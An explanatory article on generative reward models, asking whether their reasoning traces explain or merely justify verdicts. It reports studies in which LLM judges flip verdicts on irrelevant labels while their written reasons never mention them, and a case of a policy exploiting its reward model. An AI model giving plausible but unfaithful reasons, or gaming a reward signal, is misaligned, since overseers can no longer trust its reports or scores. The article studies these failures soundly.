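# Reasoning traces of reward models: what they explain and how they guide refinement

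## Reward models that write out their reasoning

A reward model scores or ranks another AI system's answers, usually to provide the signal on which that system trains. Most early reward models returned only a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes text about the answers, sometimes several pages, before it gives a score or names the better answer. This text, called the reasoning trace, can be read by an engineer investigating a low score, a person reviewing the answer, or another model revising it. How much they should rely on the trace depends on what they use it for.

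### From human preferences to a number

Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system toward goals that are hard to write down as rules, such as a helpful tone or a clear explanation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, they have the language model, now called the policy, answer many prompts, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. They normally also penalize the policy for drifting too far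 from the starting model, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy optimized hard against a proxy ends up exploiting its errors.

The standard design is the scalar reward model. Developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into one number, $r$. Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical account of paired comparisons, in which the probability that people choose answer 1 over answer 2 is

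$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The predicted probability that people pick one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 imply that people would pick the first answer about 73% of the time, and so do scores of 102 and 101. A single score therefore means little by itself, and even the difference doesn't show why an answer lost, which may have been because of a factual error, a rude tone or its length.

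Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, complain of "unexplainable scalar scores". Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, are more concerned with accuracy than with explanation, because a scalar reward model has to do any reasoning implicitly, in a single pass through the network, however hard the answer is to judge. Letting the model write out its reasoning before it scores promised to help with both problems, but making the scores more accurate need not make them explainable.

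### What a generative reward model produces

The input text contains instructions for judging, the user's prompt, and either one answer to score (pointwise judging) or two to compare (pairwise judging). Lambert reprints a well-known set of instructions from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Under these instructions, the model must act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. It must first compare the answers and give a short explanation, then finish with A, B, or C for a tie.

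The model generates its trace from this input one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on everything before it, so the trace is part of the input by the time the model reaches its verdict. The reasoning can therefore shape the verdict, but it doesn't necessarily do so, because the model may draw directly on the prompt and the answers instead.

Some models also produce a critique, which points out flaws for someone else to read. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, a critique can include a score or a preference, an explanation of it, and suggestions for revising the answer. The output ends with the verdict, a letter or a score in an agreed format. Ordinary software extracts the verdict and passes it to the training process, which does not use the remaining text.

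That final step varies between designs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the score is the probability the model assigns to a word such as "Yes" after it has finished reasoning. Ankner and colleagues keep the linear layer of a scalar reward model but run it after the critique. In their illustration, a user asks how to improve reward models, and the answer recommends better preference data and a different statistical model. According to the critique, both suggestions are correct, but the answer leaves out generating critiques. The score is 0.379, and a scalar reward model would have returned only a number like that, without the critique.

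### From prompted judges to reasoning reward models

This line of work began in 2023, when researchers prompted strong general language models to compare two answers without training them for the task, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) cites the finding that made the practice popular, which was that such judges could agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as experts agree with one another. However, Ankner and colleagues note that prompted judges generally did worse than scalar reward models on benchmarks of pairwise choice.

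In 2024 several groups tried to combine the accuracy of a trained reward model with the written critiques of a language model judge. Ankner and colleagues had a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, write critiques of good and bad answers, trained a smaller model to imitate them, and then trained the scoring layer on the smaller model's own critiques. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, was 4.65 percentage points higher than a scalar model's at the smaller of two model sizes and 5.84 points higher at the larger. Yu and colleagues, at Meta, did not use a stronger teacher. Their model wrote several critiques of each answer, each with a provisional score, and they kept those whose scores matched the human preference label.

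Mahan and colleagues dropped the scoring layer. Their model writes a trace and then a token that indicates the preferred answer. To train it, they sampled traces from the model itself and sorted them only by whether the verdict matched the human choice. One version of the training used only the traces with correct verdicts. A second version also used the incorrect ones as examples of what to avoid, and it worked better. On data like that seen in training, the second version was about as accurate as a scalar reward model, and it held up better on unfamiliar data.

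By 2025, developers had used reinforcement learning to train language models that reason at length before answering, and they applied the same technique to reward models. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) is the clearest example. Others from the same period are DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own judging principles before applying them, and RM-R1, which writes its own rubrics.

### Training on the verdict alone

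Outcome-only training rewards a reward model only for a correct verdict, whatever reasons it gives. *Reward Reasoning Model* uses about 420,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better, drawn from existing preference collections, labels from GPT-4o, and questions with checkable answers. The model receives a query and two answers, writes a long trace, and names its choice in a box at the end, with no ties allowed. The reward is +1 for the right choice and −1 for anything else. The model is given no example traces to imitate, and the reward does not depend on what its trace contains.

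Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model to solve mathematics problems, turns these payments into learning. For each question the model produces a group of $G$ outputs, which differ because generation involves chance. Each output $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, and GRPO grades the group on a curve:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

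The result, $A_i$, is the output's advantage. Training makes every token of that output more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model judges one pair of answers four times and chooses correctly three times. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.87. Each correct verdict gets an advantage of about 0.58, and the wrong one gets about −1.73. If only one verdict is correct, it gets about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58, so a rare success is strongly reinforced. If all four verdicts agree, right or wrong, every advantage is zero, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the model then learns nothing from that pair beyond a general pull toward its starting point.

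The advantage is one number for the whole output. Suppose that two of the three correct outputs identified a real error in the losing answer, while the other picked the winner for its tidier layout. All three get an advantage of 0.58, so training makes the remark about layout more likely along with everything else in those outputs. *Agon* (2026) describes the same problem in models that solve problems rather than judge them. Checking only the final answer doesn't distinguish a concise, sound trace from a long one that reached the right answer by luck. In the paper's runs, GRPO lengthened the average trace from 6,100 to 8,100 tokens and raised accuracy by seven percentage points.

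Outcome-only training can still favor good reasoning, because a model that finds the real error in a hard pair will be right more often than one that doesn't. Over many thousands of pairs, good reasoning should therefore earn more reward than bad. *Reward Reasoning Model* relies on this argument when it describes such simple rewards as enough to develop reasoning patterns that lead to correct judgments. The effect is indirect, though, and its strength depends on how often poor reasoning reaches the right answer by luck, since even random guessing is right half the time when there are two answers and no ties.

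Once trained, the reward model can supply the rewards for a policy in another round of GRPO. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a generative reward model that supplied the main reward for training a language model called Beam. It compared the policy's answers with an anchor answer. These pairwise verdicts worked better than pointwise scores, which fell within about a quarter of the available range for each group of answers. The reward model was biased toward longer answers, so the developers subtracted a penalty for length. Training with an early version of the recipe went well for a while and then collapsed because the policy had learned to exploit the reward model. Such problems give developers a practical reason to find out what a reward model bases its verdicts on.

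### Plausible, sound, faithful, useful

People who call a trace good may have any of four things in mind, and a small invented example keeps them apart. A user asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:15. Answer A is: "It is 10 minutes to 15:00 and another 2 hours 15 minutes to 17:15, so the journey takes 2 hours 25 minutes." Answer B is: "Three hours would end at 17:50. Take off 25 minutes: 2 hours 35 minutes." A is right. B has a workable method, but from 17:15 to 17:50 is 35 minutes, not 25. The reward model writes:

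> Counting forward from 14:50 gives 10 minutes plus 2 hours 15 minutes, or 2 hours 25 minutes, so A is correct. B counts back from 17:50 but subtracts 25 minutes instead of 35, so its answer is wrong. Verdict: A.

It might add a critique for whoever has to repair B: the gap to 17:50 is 35 minutes, so redo the subtraction.

A trace is *plausible* if it convinces a reader and *sound* if its reasons are true of the answers and sufficient to support the verdict. The trace above is both. Suppose the reward model had written this instead: "B works from 17:50, a time that appears nowhere in the question, so its result cannot be right. A keeps to the times given. Verdict: A." A hurried reviewer would probably accept it. But counting back from 17:50 is valid, and A also uses a time that isn't in the question, 15:00. The verdict is correct but the reason for it is bad, which is called spurious correctness.

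Mahan and colleagues give a real example of two reasoning traces that both read smoothly but support opposite verdicts, which shows that fluency is weak evidence that a verdict is right. A user had asked for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer was "Dolphin and shark", and the other listed sharks, whales and dolphins. Their trained model chose the first answer because the user had asked for two animals. An untrained judge worked through criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and chose the second answer for its detail.

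A trace is *faithful* if it states what actually determined the verdict. The contrast between faithfulness and plausibility comes from research on explaining language models. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning. Their *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct.

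A trace can be sound without being faithful. In the first trace about the train, every sentence is true and together they settle which answer is better. An engineer might then shorten answer A to "2 hours 25 minutes", change nothing else, and find that the model switches to B. If the same thing happens across hundreds of similar pairs, the most likely explanation is that the model has been picking the longer answer all along. In that case, the arithmetic in the original trace is still correct, but it didn't produce the verdict. *State over Tokens* (2025) explains more generally that reasoning text can present a valid path to a solution without being the computation that the model performed. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), an earlier study of systems that explain their decisions about images, likewise warns that an objectively correct explanation may be unfaithful when the model reached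 the same conclusion by another route.

Careful reading would not have exposed the problem, which the engineer found only by changing the input. Shortening an answer to see whether the verdict changes still gives only indirect evidence, because it is a proxy for the model's decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary by task and model.

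Finally, a trace is *useful* if it leads its reader, human or model, to a better result than the reader would reach without it. A faithful trace may not be useful. If length drives the verdict, then "A is the longer answer. Verdict: A" is faithful, but someone who used it to revise B would add a few words and leave the journey time at 2 hours 35 minutes. The same trace would be very useful to an engineer looking for faults in the reward model, so it makes little sense to call a trace useful without saying to whom and for what.

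An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Someone can use the remark that the gap is 35 minutes to correct answer B, whatever caused the reward model to choose A. But that cause matters a lot to someone deciding whether to trust the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

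### The trace and the critique

The trace is all the text that a reward model writes before its verdict, including dead ends. The critique is the part that names flaws for another reader. The model of Ankner and colleagues writes only a critique before the score, so its trace and critique are the same text. *Reward Reasoning Model* describes a model that writes a long trace and a boxed choice, with no separate critique. Other systems write a long private trace and then a short critique to pass on. In those systems the two can differ in quality, because a rambling trace can still lead to a clear, correct critique, or a careful trace to one too short to be useful.

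Experiments often examine only the critique or only the reasoning. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains generative reward models with the help of human critiques. In one of its tests, GPT-5.5 turns human feedback on a pair of answers into a checklist of three to seven items, then looks for matching claims only in the generated critique. The score is twice the amount of matching, divided by the number of claims plus the number of items. A critique with four claims, three of which fully match items on a six-item list, gets 2 × 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.6. The score is evidence of whether the critique recovers the reasons people gave, but a high score doesn't show whether those reasons affected the model's verdict. An experiment that alters a reasoning trace midway to see whether the verdict changes can provide evidence about faithfulness, but it can't show whether the critique would have helped anyone fix an answer.

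## The view that the trace explains the score

Many developers of generative reward models present the trace as an explanation of the verdict. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) make the claim most directly in *RM-R1*, where they call scalar reward models "opaque" and "hypothesize and validate" that reasoning "significantly enhances RM's interpretability and performance". *Reward Reasoning Model* credits generative reward models in general with "interpretable and faithful feedback". In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) list "interpretable reasoning traces for their decisions" as an advantage of such models. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (January 2026) still gives "more transparent supervision" as one purpose of reasoning before assigning a reward.

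Calling a trace "interpretable" can mean that someone who reads it learns why the answer got its score, which is a stronger claim than that people can read the text. There is a good case for the stronger claim. A trace contains specific claims that a reader can check against the answers, and because the model writes them before it reaches a verdict, they can influence its choice. Some designs also require the model to settle on a standard before it compares the answers, so a reader can see what the verdict should be based on. Models that judge without writing a trace usually make more mistakes, which suggests that the trace influences the verdict.

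### RM-R1: a rubric or a solution first

RM-R1's instructions divide queries into two types. If a query involves mathematics, code or several steps of inference, the model must solve the problem and then compare both answers with its own solution. If the query is ordinary conversation or a safety question, the model must write a rubric for that query, weight each criterion, justify its choices, and use the rubric to compare the answers. In both cases it must quote or paraphrase the answers as it compares them, then choose A or B.

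For a question about the length of a train journey, RM-R1 would work out the time first and then look for the answer that matches. The case for explanation is close to its strongest here, because a reader can check the solution and the step from the solution to the verdict is short. With a rubric for a chat query, the verdict is harder to check. The instructions require weights but not a score under each criterion, so a reader can't add up the scores and confirm that they favor the winner.

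Chen and colleagues trained RM-R1 in two stages. The first was distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the output of stronger ones. They collected traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that about a quarter were wrong, mostly on harder chat queries. For each wrong trace, they gave OpenAI's o3 the query, the trace and the correct choice, and o3 wrote a new trace that led to that choice. RM-R1 learned from slightly fewer than 9,000 traces in all. The second stage was outcome-only training on about 64,000 pairs.

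Neither stage of RM-R1's training checks that the rubric produced the verdict. For a quarter of the distilled examples, o3 was given the winning answer before it wrote its reasoning, so RM-R1 was trained to imitate reasons written to fit a known result. Those reasons may be sound, but the outcome-only training did not assess them.

RM-R1's 32-billion-parameter starting model scored 85.8% on RewardBench with prompting alone. Reinforcement learning without guidance on how to structure the reasoning raised the score to 89.5%. Telling the model to write rubrics added 0.6 points, having it sort queries by type added another 0.7, and starting from distilled traces added another 0.6. These three additions, which do the most to make the traces look like explanations, therefore account for about a third of the improvement on this benchmark.

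The evidence for interpretability, as distinct from accuracy, is a case study. A user asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One answer was a bare list of eleven symptoms, and the other introduced the disease and explained seven. A model trained with reinforcement learning alone chose the list, which it described as comprehensive and clearly organized. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight, flagged skin lesions and vision loss as not typical of the disease, and chose the answer with explanations.

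Chen and colleagues understandably prefer RM-R1's trace, because its objection is about medicine and a doctor could check it. A doctor might also dispute part of it, since sickled cells can block small vessels in the eye and vision problems are a recognized complication. Chen and colleagues say the case shows "faithful adherence to rubrics", meaning that the written evaluation follows the written rubric. Both are parts of the trace, and the evaluation could follow the rubric even if something else led the model to its choice.

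### DeepSeek-GRM: many traces behind one score

For each query, DeepSeek-GRM generates a few judging principles, critiques each answer under them, and gives every answer a score from 1 to 10. Its developers train it with a method called self-principled critique tuning. They first fine-tune the model on sampled outputs, after discarding outputs with wrong verdicts and queries the model gets right every time. They then apply outcome-only training, which favors whatever principles tend to precede a correct score.

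The developers argued for this design mainly by citing its accuracy and how well it uses extra computation. Chen and colleagues, who count it among the work closest to their own, describe its focus the same way. The extra computation goes into parallel samples, in which the model judges the same answers many times, with new principles each time. A separate meta reward model rates each sample, and software adds up the scores from only the best-rated ones.

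Suppose four samples give answer A scores of 7, 8, 4 and 6, and answer B scores of 6, 5, 9 and 7. B wins on total score, 27 to 25. If the meta reward model rejects the last two samples, A wins 15 to 11. In a comparison that *Reward Reasoning Model* reprints, with 32 samples per judgment, the meta reward model slightly raised average accuracy on three sets of difficult questions, from 63.6% to 65.0%.

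When a score combines several traces, it is hard to say which one explains it, because the traces may have used different principles and favored different answers. Each selected trace accounts for only one vote in the total. The meta reward model that selects the traces returns only a number, so its choices are as opaque as any scalar score.

*Reward Reasoning Model* has the same difficulty when it uses the reward model's verdicts to train a policy. In one experiment, the policy wrote eight answers to each query, and the reward model compared each answer with four other answers chosen at random. Software converted the 32 results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and those ratings became the rewards. Each verdict had a trace, but no trace explained an answer's final rating.

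### Reward Reasoning Model and Think-RM: long free-form traces

Two other designs let the model reason in any order and at length. *Reward Reasoning Model* starts from models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, gives them general criteria such as accuracy, helpfulness and level of detail, and trains them with rewards based only on the outcome. The resulting traces often go back and forth between the answers, and accuracy on RewardBench rises as the model is allowed more thinking tokens.

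Hong and colleagues built Think-RM from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with no special training in long reasoning. A larger reasoning model judged each training pair ten times, and they kept the longest trace that reached the correct verdict. Keeping the shortest correct trace instead gave lower accuracy on every benchmark they tried. They trained the model to imitate the long traces, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on the verdict. In one example, the model's trace initially favors the more complete of two recipes for an Indonesian tofu dish, but then identifies an error in it: the recipe calls for ordinary soy sauce where the dish needs a sweet variety.

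Hong and colleagues trained a policy on yes-or-no verdicts from Think-RM. They divided each verdict by the length of its trace, because a long trace often means the comparison was close. The trace's length therefore affected the reward directly, while its content could affect the reward only through the verdict.

A trace that changes direction several times may be a poor explanation of the score. *Reward Reasoning Model* prints parts of a trace about an instruction that could call for exponentiation or multiplication. The trace first rates exponentiation as more probable and the first answer as better, but later it leans toward multiplication and the second answer. It closes with a summary in which the second answer "correctly interpreted" the instruction. That summary is much more confident than the full trace supports, since the trace contains grounds for both verdicts.

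*Reward Reasoning Model* examines its traces with case studies and a count of keywords such as "wait" and "alternatively". Words associated with reflection appeared in 63.3% of the trained model's outputs, against 52.8% for the model it started from. Words associated with breaking a problem into parts fell from 16.9% to 8.4%. These counts are evidence that training changed how the model writes, but they don't show that reconsidering ever changed a verdict, let alone that the final reasons were the real ones. Hong and colleagues also support their remark about interpretability with examples, but they measured only accuracy, length and the quality of the policies they trained.

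### The argument from performance

Much of the case for treating the trace as an explanation of the score is based on accuracy. Proponents argue that if a model judges more accurately when it writes a trace, the trace must help determine the score.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) make the cleanest comparison in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They used Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer with or without reasoning ("thinking") first, so the same model could judge the same pairs under the same instructions in both modes. They showed it every pair in both orders so that a habit of choosing the first answer would not help. They also tried other ways to improve the non-thinking judge, including seven solved examples in the prompt, a rubric for each kind of query, and a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

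The results below are for the largest model they tested, which has four billion parameters. Compute is relative to the non-thinking judge, and the averages weight the four categories equally.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0× |
| Several verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0× |
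| Seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2× |
| Rubric supplied | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3× |
| Reference answer supplied | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4× |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8× |

Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10.5 points. The seven examples raised it by 4.5 points and took more than four times as much computation as thinking. Combining several verdicts tripled the computation and raised accuracy by less than one point. The improvement from thinking therefore depends on the model being able to write down an intermediate result and build on it, and not only on the extra computation.

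Results from Think-RM also support this view. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors without favoring attractive style, Think-RM scored 75.1% with traces of about 1,800 tokens. A model trained to write shorter rationales scored 68.6% with a majority vote over 16 rationales, which used more than 6,300 tokens.

Thinking also made the Qwen3 judge's verdicts more consistent when the input was altered. Jayarao and colleagues added irrelevant statements, for example that 90% of people preferred one of the answers. They also swapped the order of the answers and padded the worse one with extra words. Across six such tests, the verdict stayed the same about 91% of the time with thinking and 85% without. But on the Chat Hard pairs, labels naming the supposed source of an answer, such as ChatGPT or a human expert, changed the verdict slightly more often with thinking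 than without.

Chen and colleagues ran another useful control in RM-R1, training one model on about 9,000 distilled traces and another on the same pairs with only the correct choice as a target. The first averaged 79.2% over three benchmarks and the second 76.6%. They also took a model that had learned from the traces and trained it to answer directly on the full data. It scored 77.8%, compared with 77.4% for a model that had never been trained on traces. The full RM-R1, which kept writing traces, scored 81.2%. Some of its lead may come from reinforcement learning, which the models that answered directly did not receive. Still, having learned from traces seems to help much less than writing one when judging.

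In other settings the gains are smaller or absent. *Reward Reasoning Model* includes a control called DirectJudge, which uses the same base models and training data but is trained to give its choice immediately. On RewardBench, reasoning raised the score by 2.0 points with seven billion parameters (82.2% against 80.2%) and by 0.8 with 32 billion (91.2% against 90.4%). For the larger model, reasoning raised the score on reasoning queries from 90.9% to 98.3% but lowered it on Chat Hard from 85.1% to 81.1%.

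In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) had 25 models judge answers to questions about images, one criterion at a time. Training for reasoning did not improve the models' judgments on reasoning tasks, and it made them worse at recognizing that one answer could be better on one criterion and worse on another. Extra computation during judging helped OpenAI's o4-mini most clearly and had inconsistent effects on the other models.

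It is unclear whether larger models gain less from a trace. The DirectJudge comparison suggests that they do. Chen and colleagues found that the benefit of their training grew with model size from 7 to 32 billion parameters, but they compared trained models with untrained ones, so that benefit includes much more than the effect of writing a trace. Jayarao and colleagues found a gain of close to ten points at all three sizes they tested, but none of their models had more than 4 billion parameters.

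### From a gain in accuracy to an explanation

These comparisons are good evidence that writing a trace improves some verdicts. Showing that the trace explains the score takes more evidence, because that claim is about the specific reasons a reader finds in a particular trace.

One problem is that most verdicts would have been the same anyway. On reasoning queries the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge was right 77.1% of the time without thinking and 96.1% with it. Even if the overlap between the two sets of correct verdicts is as small as it can be, the share that is correct in both modes is at least

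$$0.771 + 0.961 - 1 = 0.732$$

So for nearly three quarters of these pairs, at a minimum, the model would have picked the same winner without the trace. The trace may still have contributed to the choice in those cases, since a model can reach the same choice in different ways, but the gain in accuracy is no evidence either way. A trace chosen at random will most likely come from one of these pairs.

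The gain in accuracy also doesn't show which parts of the trace affected the verdict. Suppose a judge solves an arithmetic problem correctly, then praises the winning answer's clear layout and friendly tone. If only the solution affected the verdict, accuracy would still rise, but the comments on layout and tone would be false as explanations. The Qwen3 results are compatible with this. On reasoning queries, supplying a reference answer without any thinking recovered 8.6 of the 19 points that thinking added, so a good part of the benefit comes from having something to compare the answers with.

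Results from Think-RM suggest more directly that much of the model's reasoning before reinforcement learning contributed little to getting the verdict right. Training shortened its average trace on RM-Bench from about 3,200 tokens to 1,800, while accuracy barely changed, from 75.2% to 75.1%. Training also changed the model, so this isn't the same as deleting text from a fixed trace.

Writing a trace can also make no real difference to a model's accuracy. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters judged 71.6% of safety pairs correctly without thinking and 71.7% with it. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on safety and Chat Hard in both modes, which is worse than guessing. A reader could not tell from the form of such a trace that it had not helped.

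High accuracy can also come from a cue that has nothing to do with the quality of an answer. While preparing RM-R1's training data, Chen and colleagues found a group of examples, about 30% of a popular preference collection, in which every losing answer contained a formatting marker that the winning answers lacked. The losing answers also tended to be several turns long and the winning ones a single turn. They removed the whole group. A reward model trained on it could have learned to pick winners by the marker, which would have made it very accurate on similar data, while writing traces about clarity or correctness.

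Some evidence also suggests that the most accurate traces are not the ones closest to human reasons. Hong and colleagues trained one version of their model on human annotators' written justifications for their own preferences, which are natural training material if the aim is to explain a preference to a person. On data like that seen in training, this version was nearly as accurate as Think-RM (81.0% against 81.5%), but on RM-Bench it scored 67.8%, more than seven points below Think-RM. A developer who selects traces for accuracy alone would choose Think-RM's long traces, whether or not they explain anything better.

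The argument from performance rules out the view that the trace has no effect on the verdict, but it doesn't show how often the stated reason is what produced the verdict. *Sailing by the Stars* likewise treats the consistency and faithfulness of these explanations as not yet shown. Accuracy scores can't settle the question, so researchers would have to alter a stated reason and see whether the verdict changes. They could learn whether the reasons are at least sound by checking them separately from the verdict.

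## The view that the trace justifies a verdict reached on other grounds

A sceptic can accept that writing a trace makes a reward model more accurate and still doubt that the trace gives the real reasons for the verdict. On this view, the model often chooses an answer because of something the trace never mentions, such as the answer's length or supposed source, and then writes a plausible justification for it. *Judging the Justification* (2026), which proposes a way to train generative reward models to give better rationales, warns that the evidence in a rationale may not faithfully support the verdict.

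This view is hard to test because researchers need to know what influenced a verdict without relying on the model's own account. One solution is to attach an irrelevant label, called a cue, to each answer and see whether it changes the verdict. Researchers then check whether the model's stated reasons mention the cue.

### Swapping the labels on two answers

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this experiment on two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They showed each judge pairs of answers and labelled each answer with an invented sentence, for example that it dated from 1950 or from 2025. They then swapped the labels and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Their settings removed chance from the models' output, so any change in the verdict almost certainly came from the labels. They used 100 pairs from ELI5, a collection of Reddit answers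 that explain things in simple terms, and 100 from LitBench, which contains short stories written to a prompt.

The experiment has two measures. The verdict shift rate is meant to be the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped. In practice, the researchers calculated the difference in how often the judge chose the first answer:

$$\text{shift} = P(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{new, old}) - P(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{old, new})$$

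On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer was labeled 2025 and in 42 when it was labeled 1950, a shift of 30 percentage points. Subtracting one count from the other cancels out any consistent tendency to choose the first answer. GPT-4o seems to have had such a tendency with stories, since it chose the first story 77 times when that story had the newer label and 61 times when it had the older one.

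The calculation can undercount flips. If every verdict that changed moved toward the newer label, then 30 verdicts changed. But some may have moved the other way and offset others, and as many as 86 changed verdicts could produce the same totals of 72 and 42. The shift rate is therefore a minimum, and a rate of zero doesn't prove that the labels had no effect.

The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of written reasons that mention the label. None of the 200 reasons GPT-4o wrote in the ELI5 date test mentioned the date label, and the rate was also zero for every other label in the study. The date labels decided which answer won in at least 30 pairs, while the reasons discussed qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

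### Six judges and six kinds of label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education to the earlier ones for date and source. The GPT-4o results in the two papers are nearly identical, so they are best treated as one finding. The table gives the shift, then the acknowledgment rate, for the LitBench stories. A positive shift favors the story labeled as new, human-written or by an educated author.

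| Judge | New or old | Human or AI | Educated or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% / 0% | 16% / 0% | 8% / 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% / 1% | 7% / 0% | 19% / 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31% / 0% | 45% / 1.5% | 35% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29% / 5% | 25% / 0% | 74% / 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71% / 0% | 25% / 0% | 65% / 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 46% / 5.5% |

With only 100 pairs per test, chance could explain a shift of a few points but not shifts of 30% or 71%. Labels for the author's gender had no consistent effect, with shifts ranging from −6% to 4%, and no judge mentioned gender.

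Some of the labels may be relevant. A scientific explanation written in 1950 may well be out of date, and a judge with no other information about two answers has some reason to prefer the expert's. On ELI5, the failure may therefore be more that the judge leaves the label out of its reasons than that it uses the label. The stories are a better test, because it is hard to see why being written in 2025 would make a story better. Claude 3 Haiku's 71% shift, without a single mention of the date, is therefore the most striking result for the sceptic.

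Some judges did mention the labels on ELI5. Qwen3-235B shifted by 32% under the date labels and mentioned them in 57% of its reasons, and it mentioned education in 76%. Mentioning the labels didn't make the judge less biased. The rates also cover all the reasons, not just those for verdicts that flipped, so the 57% could include every verdict that the date decided or none of them.

A judge's reasons can also mention a label that makes no measurable difference to its verdicts. On ELI5, 46% of Qwen3-235B's reasons mentioned the author's ethnicity, but its verdicts shifted by only 3%. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) draws the same distinction between perceiving a cue and using it, since judges' reasons sometimes mentioned one answer's citations even when the verdict was a tie. A high acknowledgment rate is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. A rate of zero alongside a large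 shift is easier to interpret, because none of the reasons named the factor that decided the shifted verdicts.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) suggests how a label can change a verdict while the stated reasons refer only to the text. Fourteen models judged passages in 30 literary styles, labeled as written by a person or by an AI. The models treated features typical of the genre as a strength when a passage had a human label, but dismissed the same features as formulaic when the same passage had an AI label. A reader who checked these reasons against the passage would find the features they describe, but could not tell that the label had determined whether those features counted for or against it.

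### Reasons that change while the verdict stays the same

The shift rate detects a label's effect only if the label changes the verdict. A label might also leave the verdict the same but change the reasons given for it, which would suggest that the judge adapts its explanation to whatever information it has. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, set out to measure both effects. They call a judge cue-invariant if changing the cues but not the texts affects neither its verdicts nor the measurable features of its explanations.

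Five small open models, with seven to nine billion parameters, compared pairs of summaries under five conditions:

- no labels;
- labels that attribute one summary to an LLM and the other to an older program that extracts sentences from the document;
- the same labels the wrong way round;
- an impressive-looking badge that carries no information;
- reversed labels, followed by the correct ones and a chance to revise the verdict.

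In most of the tests, the same LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have won. Two people compared 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

The labels had a large effect on the verdicts. Without labels, Gemma-2-9B chose the first summary in 540 of 1,000 comparisons. When that summary carried the LLM label, Gemma chose it all 1,000 times. But when Tapwal and colleagues reversed the labels, Gemma still chose it 800 times, and two other judges chose it every time under both labelings. A judge that favored the LLM label should have switched to the other summary, so it isn't clear that the judges were responding to the content of the labels.

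To measure changes in the explanations, the researchers took the cases in which the verdict was the same with reversed labels as with none. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(e_{\text{reversed}}, e_{\text{none}})}{2}$$

The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, so $\delta$ runs from 0 to 1, with unrelated texts at 0.5. Tapwal and colleagues report average drift of 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations.

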